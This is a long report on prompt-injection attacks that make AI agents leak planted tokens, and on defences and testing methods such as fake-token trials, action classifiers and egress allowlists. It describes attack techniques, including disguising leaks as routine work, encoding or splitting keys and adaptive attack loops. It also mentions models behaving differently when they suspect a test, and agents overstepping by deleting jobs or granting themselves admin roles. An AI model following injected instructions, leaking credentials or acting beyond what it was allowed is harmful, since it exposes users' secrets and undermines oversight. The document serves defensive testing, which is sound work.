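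Only a small number of the injections aimed to steal data, and these were crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes one that instructed the AI to email a computer's list of user accounts and the contents of a folder that normally holds login keys. Google's researchers did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as copies of those security researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections of all kinds rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the researchers did not publish the starting number, so the rise could represent very few pages.

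This is decent evidence about ordinary websites, but weak evidence about the attacks in the table. The archive leaves out most social media, and because it holds public web pages, it would not contain a company's email or Jira tickets. A search for typical phrases would also miss text that reads like a routine business request. Only the Antigravity attack began on the kind of page that Google's researchers searched, and even that page might not have contained the phrases they looked for.

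Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026) reports ten sets of injected instructions on live websites, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists theft of API keys among their aims. Finding such text does not show that any agent obeyed it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) also reports injections on real websites. Proofpoint, a security company, highlights one in which a scam page used hidden text to get an AI reviewer to approve its advertising, which is fraud but not credential theft.

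The attempts closest to the GitHub demonstrations led Microsoft to begin its research. Its analysts had seen injected text in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one case, someone opened an issue in a copy of a large documentation project, presented as a request for diagnostic features. The agent added hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have stolen session tokens from the documentation site's visitors, not from the agent itself. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which texts work before disclosing or exploiting them, so this may have been another researcher.

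In July 2026 Proofpoint reported that sellers on underground forums were advertising tools for prompt injection, which it described as "still experimental". Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, adds that some are available by subscription. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and Proofpoint sells protection against such threats. But renting out these tools could make attempts more common, because attackers would not need the skill to write their own.

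None of these reports identifies an organisation that lost a working token because its agent obeyed an outsider's text, and investigators did not attribute the Salesloft Drift thefts to prompt injection. Such a theft could go unrecognised, though, because the company might learn of it only when someone misused the token, and might have little evidence linking the misuse to a ticket the agent had read weeks before.

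## Testing whether an agent gives up a planted token

The researchers' demonstrations prove that agents can leak credentials, but don't measure how often they do. A company can test its own agent by giving it a fake token, planting an attacker's text in something it reads, and recording what it tries to send. Researchers have run thousands of tests like this. A leak is clear evidence of a weakness, but a test without leaks is harder to interpret, because a small change in the planted text can make the same model go from never leaking to always leaking.

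### How to test without risking a real token

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) used a simple test that a company can copy. They gave an agent a made-up session token that unlocks nothing, told it to send the token only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page. The tool for sending data only recorded the address and the contents, so nothing left the researchers' computer even when an attack worked.

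Each attack consisted of two runs, one with a clean page and one with planted text. It counted as a success only if the agent kept the token in the clean run and leaked it in the run with planted text. An agent that leaks the token in both runs has a fault that the planted text didn't cause. Salbego (2026) also isolates one variable at a time in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a study of 14 models.

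To test for the Supabase leak, a company could copy its database, replace the contents of the integration_tokens table with a fake token and plant instructions in a support ticket. The tester then asks the agent for the latest tickets, as the developer did. The attack succeeds only if the fake token ends up where an outsider could read it, which here means any row the customer's role can see. The tester should separately record whether the agent queried the token table, because an agent that reads the token but fails to send it out may succeed next time.

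The score should come from the recorded tool calls, not the agent's own account. An agent may report sending a token when the call failed, or refuse in its final reply after an earlier call already sent the token.

The scorer also has to recognise a disguised token. When Rahman and Kim asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to encode the fake token, it managed five of the six encodings they tried. Microsoft's researchers got a key out of Claude Code by having the agent leave off the beginning of the key. Searching only for the complete token would miss these cases, so the scorer should also decode the recorded data and look for fragments.

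A fake token should have the same format as the company's real tokens but give no access to anything. The token in *The Framing Gap* contained the word "SECRET", and in one test ChatGPT refused to reveal it, replying that the page held only a placeholder. A realistic token makes that kind of response less likely.

Two more checks guard against a misleading result of zero leaks. The tester should confirm that the agent finished the user's task, since an agent that does nothing can't leak the token. Before the real test, the tester should also openly ask the agent to send the fake token to the recorder. If no leak is then recorded, the recorder is broken or the agent can't use the tool.

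### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim first tried ten kinds of fairly obvious attack, such as a direct order to send the token or an order hidden in the page's code. GPT-4o did not leak the token in any of 200 paired runs. A company that ran only these tests might reasonably have thought the model was safe.

The researchers then wrote eight versions of one of the ten attacks. One plainly asked the agent to leak the token. The others presented the leak as a routine part of the task, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o never leaked the token for the plain version, but leaked it in all 20 runs for each of the two strongest rewordings. One of those two never worked on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

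| Model | Leaks in the ten obvious attacks | Leaks in the eight versions of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and four are small enough to run on a good home computer, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between the columns is more informative because it shows how much a model's score can depend on the choice of attack texts.

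Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of the two strongest injections and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the paraphrases and averaged 52 percent. They calculate that an attacker who tries three of the paraphrases at random has a 96 percent chance of getting the token.

The 96 percent figure can be reconstructed from the published averages, which fit two paraphrases that always worked, one that worked six times in ten and two that never worked. Of the ten ways to choose three paraphrases from the five, only one leaves out both that always worked. The attacker then depends on the one that works six times in ten, so the overall chance of failure is a tenth of 40 percent, or 4 percent. The 96 percent therefore applies to an attacker who already has a good idea and only needs to vary the wording.

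Inventing a new pretext that worked was harder. The researchers wrote 13 pages around new pretexts, expecting some to succeed, but GPT-4o never leaked the token in 130 attempts. When they instead changed a single detail in a page that already worked, some of the new versions also succeeded, one of them in 60 percent of attempts. An attacker who gets hold of one working text can therefore produce others much more easily than one who starts from scratch.

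#### Why the wording matters so much

The agent in these tests had an explicit rule to protect the token, but the rule made little difference. When Rahman and Kim removed it, GPT-4o still ignored every obvious attack, and its leak rate on the reworded ones rose only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent. They conclude that the model took the planted text as part of its task, rather than weighing it against the rule and deciding to break the rule.

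This agrees with Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion, in which a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. In their experiment with harmful chat requests, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent when they kept the attacker's argument but removed the style that made it resemble the model's own reasoning. If the model's response had depended on the argument's merits, or on reliably tracking its source, both versions should have had similar success rates.

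Both results mean that a test set has to include attacks that sound like ordinary work, because a set of only blunt commands mostly measures whether the model recognises blunt commands.

#### The model and the finished product

Rahman and Kim also put some of the reworded pages online and asked ChatGPT to summarise them. It did not reveal the fake token in any of 48 valid attempts, although the same texts worked up to 100 percent of the time on GPT-4o outside ChatGPT. The researchers could not tell why the results differed. ChatGPT might have been running a different model, filtering the page or following stricter standing instructions. They checked only whether the token appeared in the reply, and gave ChatGPT no connected tool for sending it elsewhere.

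A company should therefore test the complete agent it plans to use, with the same tools, settings and approval rules. It cannot reliably infer how that agent will behave from a bad result for the model alone or a good result for someone else's product.

### A password alone and a password among other data

Rahman and Kim's agent made a single decision with the token already in its context. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested a banking agent with 11 tools on 16 tasks that it worked through in several steps. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates workplaces and services for agents and plants instructions in the data.

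The planted text asked the agent to email the customer's data to an outsider. One of its four versions asked for only the password, two asked for the password and one or two other details, and one left out the password. The researchers tried every version with every task on six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Of the six models, only Meta's Llama 4 ever gave up the password when the planted text asked for nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, but it complied in 93 percent of cases when the text asked for other personal data instead. Its caution was specific to the password, since it followed nearly every other instruction from the same attacker.

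The models were less cautious about the password when the request also asked for other details. With one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in three of 16 tasks (18.75 percent) and Llama 4 in two (12.5 percent). With two other details, four of the six models leaked it at least some of the time. But these counts are small, and GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked no passwords with the longer request. The study is fair evidence that a model may include a password in a longer list after refusing to send it alone, but it can't show how much each extra detail raises the risk.

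The password figures come from a recount. Alizadeh and colleagues first counted an attack as successful if any personal data got out, even if the agent sent the account balance but refused to send the password. That definition makes sense for a bank worried about privacy, but a test for token leaks needs to count the token separately. Otherwise, leaks of the harmless data requested with it will dominate the result.

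Simakov's attack on Cursor also worked only once the request in the ticket no longer mentioned API keys by name. Tests should therefore include requests for the token along with other data and requests that don't describe it as a credential.

### A thousand hidden instructions per model

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested many more attack texts. Their agent could search a company's internal documents, which contained a secret code for a fictional project, and could fetch web pages. The researchers asked it to summarise a blog post that contained instructions in white text on a white background. For the attack to succeed, the agent had to look up the code, put it in a web address and request that address.

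The address led to a server that logged every request. Each attack had its own identifier in the address, so the log showed which texts had worked. This is a good way to count successes, because the request that proves an attack worked is the one an attacker would need.

The researchers made 12 versions of each of 89 attack templates, including the unaltered original, and ran each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on every model. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the code in 72.4 percent of them. Most of the other models leaked it in less than 10 percent, and several, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, never did. These models are newer than those in the other two studies, but their makers have replaced many of them too.

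Model size was a poor predictor of how often a model leaked the token. The largest Qwen model leaked it far more often than one about a seventh of its size, while the larger of OpenAI's two open models leaked it slightly less often than the smaller. Rall and colleagues think the developer's safety training matters more than size. This seems plausible because models from the same company scored similarly.

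Disguising the instructions, for example by translating them into Hindi, encoding them or replacing words with emoji, usually made them less effective, and the plain originals worked best. Several of the most effective templates used tricks that had been public since at least 2023. A tester can therefore start with published attacks, which take few resources to run and still work on some models.

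### What a run without leaks can show

If a company makes 100 attempts and the token never gets out, the true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that works once in 200 attempts will often fail 100 times in a row. By the rule of three, the rate after *n* independent attempts without a success is probably no higher than about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

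(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a run of *n* failures would happen less than one time in 20.

| Test with no leaks | Attempts | Upper bound (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reworded attacks (Rahman and Kim) | 48 | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, new pretexts (Rahman and Kim) | 130 | 2.3% |
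| GPT-4o, obvious attacks (Rahman and Kim) | 200 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, web search attacks (Rall and colleagues) | 1,068 | 0.3% |

Rahman and Kim give slightly higher bounds, such as 7.4 percent for the 48 attempts on ChatGPT, because they use the Wilson interval, which gives 3.84/(*n* + 3.84) when there are no successes. The difference rarely matters in practice.

A company needs about 300 attempts without a leak to put the upper bound on the leak rate at 1 percent, and about 3,000 to put it at 0.1 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high for an agent that reads public support tickets. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

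#### Repeats of one scenario

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeats of the same planted text are not, because they share whatever makes that text effective or ineffective on the model. If a tester happens to choose one of the paraphrases that never worked on GPT-4o, 300 repeats will produce 300 failures and an apparent bound of 1 percent, even though another paraphrase might work every time.

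The 200 obvious attacks on GPT-4o consisted of ten texts, each repeated 20 times. If each text either always worked or never did, the repeats would add no information and the tester would have only ten results. The exact bound would then be 26 percent instead of 1.5 percent. The real figure lies between the two because chance affects individual runs.

VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If repeated attempts were independent, 20 would have given a 98 percent chance of success, but the rate reached only 78.6 percent after 200. Attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

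A few repeats are still worthwhile. Rahman and Kim tested the same set-up twice, with 160 runs each time, and got 64 leaks (40 percent) the first time and 51 (32 percent) the second. But after the first few repeats, a tester learns more from changing the injected text, the task or the place where the instructions are planted than from another repeat. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

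### What developers report for newer models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and the figures have improved quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Individual attempts worked 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent of the time with them.

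The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the true success rate. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 scenarios with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, so the improvement is smaller than the headline suggests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

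Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against instructions in the conversation and 97.13 percent against instructions in outside content. If the second score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew about, on one type of connection to outside services.

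These scores can't be used to rank the companies, because one may count single attempts, another may count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and a third may count only familiar attacks. They also don't measure whether an agent would leak a planted token from a particular company's database. But they do suggest that a current model will resist most of the crude attacks that worked in 2025.

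Tests of the newest models also call for caution because the models may recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 43 percent of the transcripts from a general behaviour audit, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The audit wasn't about prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changes behaviour. A model that suspects a test might well guard a token more carefully than usual, which is another reason to make the fake token and the surrounding data look real.

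### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how it would handle an attacker who can see what failed and try something else. GPT-5 nano resisted all 1,068 attacks in the web search study, which by the rule of three would put its leak rate below 0.3 percent. But Ye and colleagues got the same model to upload a secret file more than half the time by imitating a model's own reasoning. This new kind of attack revealed a much larger weakness than another thousand of the old ones could have, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different agents and secrets.

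The same thing has happened to commercial tests. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of Claude Code in which 72 scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successful attacks. A researcher then succeeded with a new attack. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security assessments and has reason to advertise this, but if the claim is right, Google's customers would have learned little about these attacks from a perfect score on every other benchmark.

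A company can adapt the injected text to the agent's behavior in its own test. A tester, or an AI model in that role, writes the text, checks the recorded calls to see how far the agent got, and revises the text. If the agent ignored the text, the tester needs a different pretext, but if it read the token and then stopped, the tester may only need to change how the token would be sent out. The company should report how many attempts, or hours of work, it took to get the first leak.

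If the tester runs out of time without a leak, the rule of three does not apply, because each attempt depended on the ones before it. The company knows only that this tester failed with these tools and this much time. It still learns more than it would from the same number of runs using a published list, since a real attacker will work in much the same way as the tester.

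## What filters, classifiers and approval prompts stop

A company that finds its agent leaking a planted token can remove some of the agent's access or add a check that catches bad actions. Adding a check is usually far less work, because the agent keeps all its tools and nobody has to reorganise the database. The check can also catch mistakes that no attacker caused. In tests Anthropic published in 2026, the best checks stopped almost every attack, including hundreds of attempts that worked on the same models without checks.

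There are three main kinds of defense. An input filter scans a web page or a ticket for injected instructions before the model reads it. An action classifier checks each tool call the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. An approval prompt leaves that decision to the user.

### Inside auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that replaces most approval prompts with an input filter and an action classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the input filter scans whatever a tool returns, such as a file or a web page. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the filter adds a warning and passes the text on. The model still reads the attacker's instructions, so the filter helps only if the warning keeps the model from following them.

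The action classifier is a separate language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results so that an attacker's text can't reach the classifier directly, and withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a stranger's web address. If the agent follows it, the classifier receives the tool call that sends the passwords, but not the file's contents or any user message asking for this.

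An action classifier addresses the confused deputy problem more directly than an ordinary permission check does, because it can compare the agent's query with the developer's request. The database in the Supabase demonstration could not make that comparison. The developer had asked for the latest tickets, which gave the agent little reason to read a table of credentials.

In auto mode, the classifier doesn't check every action. The agent can read and search files without a check, because reading changes nothing, and can also edit files in the project folder unchecked, because the user can review the edits later. Web requests, terminal commands and calls to connected services such as a database do go through the classifier. An agent can therefore read a token from a file unchecked, and the classifier can first block it when it tries to send the token.

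The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each call, then reasons step by step about only the calls it flagged. Anthropic tested it on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The quick decision alone missed 1.8 percent of the leaks and blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls. With the slower step added, the classifier missed 5.7 percent of the leaks and blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary calls. The slower step is probably worth adding for a programmer who would otherwise switch the checks off because of false alarms. A company whose agent holds production tokens might prefer the quick decision alone, at least for calls that send data outside.

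The classifier did worse on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missing 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

A block doesn't end the session. The agent may look for another way to do the task, and auto mode hands control to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps false alarms from ruining long tasks, but it also lets an agent following an injected instruction try several times.

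### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including the test of 72 injection scenarios that Heaton discusses. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the test, using attacks aimed at irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts, ten per scenario, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

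The article doesn't specify whether the 720 attempts were split among the three models, but its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that each model was tested on all of them. When that model had its fullest permissions, 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded, which matches 137 out of 720 but no whole number out of 240. If each model was tested on all 720, the rule of three puts the true success rate against each Claude model probably below about 0.4 percent, assuming all the runs are independent, or below about 4 percent if only the 72 scenarios are.

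Most of this result comes from the models' own resistance to the attacks. With auto mode off and no approval prompts, Anthropic found that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Across three models, that would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to none could easily be due to chance. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the test, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode.

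We can see how much a check helps only when the model often fails without it. In the same test, for example, OpenAI's automatic review of actions cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, a success rate of 5.83 percent.

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives stronger evidence. Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, the attacks worked on Claude Mythos 5 in 29.7 percent of attempts, nearly as often as on Opus 4.8. In auto mode, they never worked on Mythos 5 and worked on Opus 4.8 in 0.08 percent of attempts, a drop from about 406 successes to one for Opus 4.8. A difference that large is hard to explain except by the checks. However, the card describes attackers who refine their texts against the model, which is not the same as refining them against auto mode.

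Input filters on their own have a more mixed record. In the card's coding tests, one filter cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 percent, but on Mythos 5 only from 0.45 to 0.41 percent. Results also depend heavily on the filter's quality, so a buyer learns very little from being told only that a product filters for prompt injection. In Anthropic's earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, its old safeguards lowered the success rate from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

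Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the action classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks that got through to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

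That 7 percent applies to harmful actions the agent has already proposed, and a current model proposes few of them. If a model followed one injected instruction in 100 and the classifier missed 7 percent of the resulting actions, 0.07 percent of the attacks would succeed. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which is less likely when the harmful action resembles the user's task. If the developer in the Supabase demonstration had asked the agent to answer the tickets, posting a message to the customer would have been part of the task, and the classifier would have had to detect the attack from the message's contents.

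### Approval fatigue

The approval prompts that auto mode replaces are weak. For the August article, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent). Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89 percent).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

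The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing harmless requests stop reading them. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. About 62 percent of users have bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

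Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment is better evidence, but its testers weren't working on their own projects or risking their own credentials, so a developer at work might be more careful. The planted commands were also dangerous in general rather than attempts to leak a token, so a company's staff might not catch leaks at the same 13.6 percent rate. Still, greater care seems unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

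When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of them probably just want the work done differently, but the rate suggests that people think more carefully about a rare question on something important than about a prompt for every command.

The approval prompt also has to show users enough to judge the request. Supabase warns users to check that no part of a request is off screen. Even a fully visible request can mislead users. *Silent Egress* notes that they typically can't tell whether a web request described as a connectivity check is legitimate.

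Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison also points out that the classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results.

### Attackers who know the defence

Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks, and tests with fixed sets have overstated how well defences work before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

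In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote an attack text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios tried by both, one of the automated methods succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Four of the 12 defences were input filters. Nasr and colleagues got more than 90 percent of their attacks past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent past the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look malicious. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A filter strict enough to block that text would also block a lot of genuine office mail, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

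Two other defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

Unlike a stranger writing to a support address, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Most of the filters were also small models that read the attacker's text directly, whereas auto mode's action classifier is a larger model that never receives that text. The 90 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would get past auto mode. It does show that a score near zero means little when nobody has attacked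 the defence itself. Nicholas Carlini, a lead author of the paper, later contributed to Anthropic's August article, so Anthropic knew of the problem.

Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past auto mode in small trials outside the 72 scenarios. Willison (2026) agrees in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the method was not a classic prompt injection. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outbound network traffic. This fits Anthropic's advice in the August article that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

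Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Google found on public websites were unsophisticated.

### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker who keeps trying can get past a classifier that stops 99 percent of leaks. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the defence would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 2,000.

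*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, an average of nearly 600 per person. Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, 100 independent attempts, far fewer than the average participant made, would have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one success.

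Real attempts aren't independent, however, so repetition helps the attacker less than this calculation predicts. The Opus 5 system card has results for single and repeated attempts, which make it possible to compare the prediction with what happened:

| Test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
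| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, coding, input filter | 200 | 0.18% | 30% | 10% (4 of 40 scenarios) |

The measured figures are lower because the successes cluster in a few scenarios. A company faces less risk if its agent isn't in one of those scenarios, but it can't easily know that in advance. With the input filter on, fewer than one attempt in 500 worked, but an attacker with 200 tries still got through in one scenario in ten.

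Models and filters are both improving. In a graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported in February 2026, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1 percent, or 8 of 14 scenarios. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios, both with and without safeguards.

Anthropic argues in the card that real attackers have a harder time than its testers, because they don't know the details of the target system and risk detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about an attacker who sends 100 strange tickets to one company. But an attacker who would accept anyone's token can send one ticket to each of 100 companies, and none of them will notice a pattern.

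### Warnings in the prompt and rules on the network

The easiest defence to add is a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Supabase put such a warning around its query results and tested it on less capable models, which are more susceptible to injection, to make sure that even they did not follow the injected instructions. It also experimented with using language models to look for dangerous content. It published no figures but concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

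Testing on weaker models is a sensible precaution, but Rahman and Kim's results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini show that passing such a test doesn't prove a stronger model is safe.

*Silent Egress*, published by four eBay researchers in February 2026, compares warnings of this kind with network rules. The researchers built an agent that automatically loads a preview of any web address in the conversation. They put a secret in the agent's context, planted instructions in a web page and asked for a summary. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88 percent of 480 runs. In 95 percent of those cases, its final answer looked harmless, so a filter that checked only the answer would have missed the leak.

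They then tested each defence in 30 runs:

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
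| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The most useful result came from the allowlist, which blocked every request even though the model followed the injected instructions in every run, as it did with no defence. The test used an attacker's address that was obviously not on the list, which made the requests easy to block. On a real list, a permitted site may give outsiders a way to read the data.

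The other results of zero are weaker evidence. The block on suspicious addresses matched words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's example attack addresses. The researchers explain the word filter's 23.3 percent by suggesting that the model sometimes reformatted the secret. But the filter would not have matched a reformatted secret, so some of those requests should have reached the attacker, and none did.

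The filter for random-looking strings recorded no attempts, although neither the model nor the attack had changed. It blocks values with an entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the characters are) above 4 bits per character. The paper's example key scores about 3.8, so the filter would have let it through. Something other than the filter probably explains the absence of attempts, so a company shouldn't rely on this result when choosing what to install.

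The researchers also had the agent split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. This made the attack less reliable, but at least part of the secret still reached the attacker in 60 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the set-up. A filter that searches each request for a complete key would miss the pieces, but an allowlist would block them for the same reason it blocks the whole key.

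The agent ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters. A current large model would probably respond much better to a warning, so the percentages for the instruction and the labels are a poor guide to today's products. The allowlist would give the same result with any model, because the network enforces it after the model produces its output.

### Harms that an egress rule can't prevent

Supporters of filters can fairly reply that an agent can do a lot of damage without sending anything out. In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs that were still running. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions, which a limit on where data may go would not have done.

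An action classifier can also cover outbound channels that a network rule has to leave open, such as the company's own support page in the Supabase demonstration.

Auto mode also did better in data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment with paid testers.

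Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to just one retry. Convenience affects security because people switch off defences that get in their way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and a classifier that catches most dangerous actions is a large improvement for those users.

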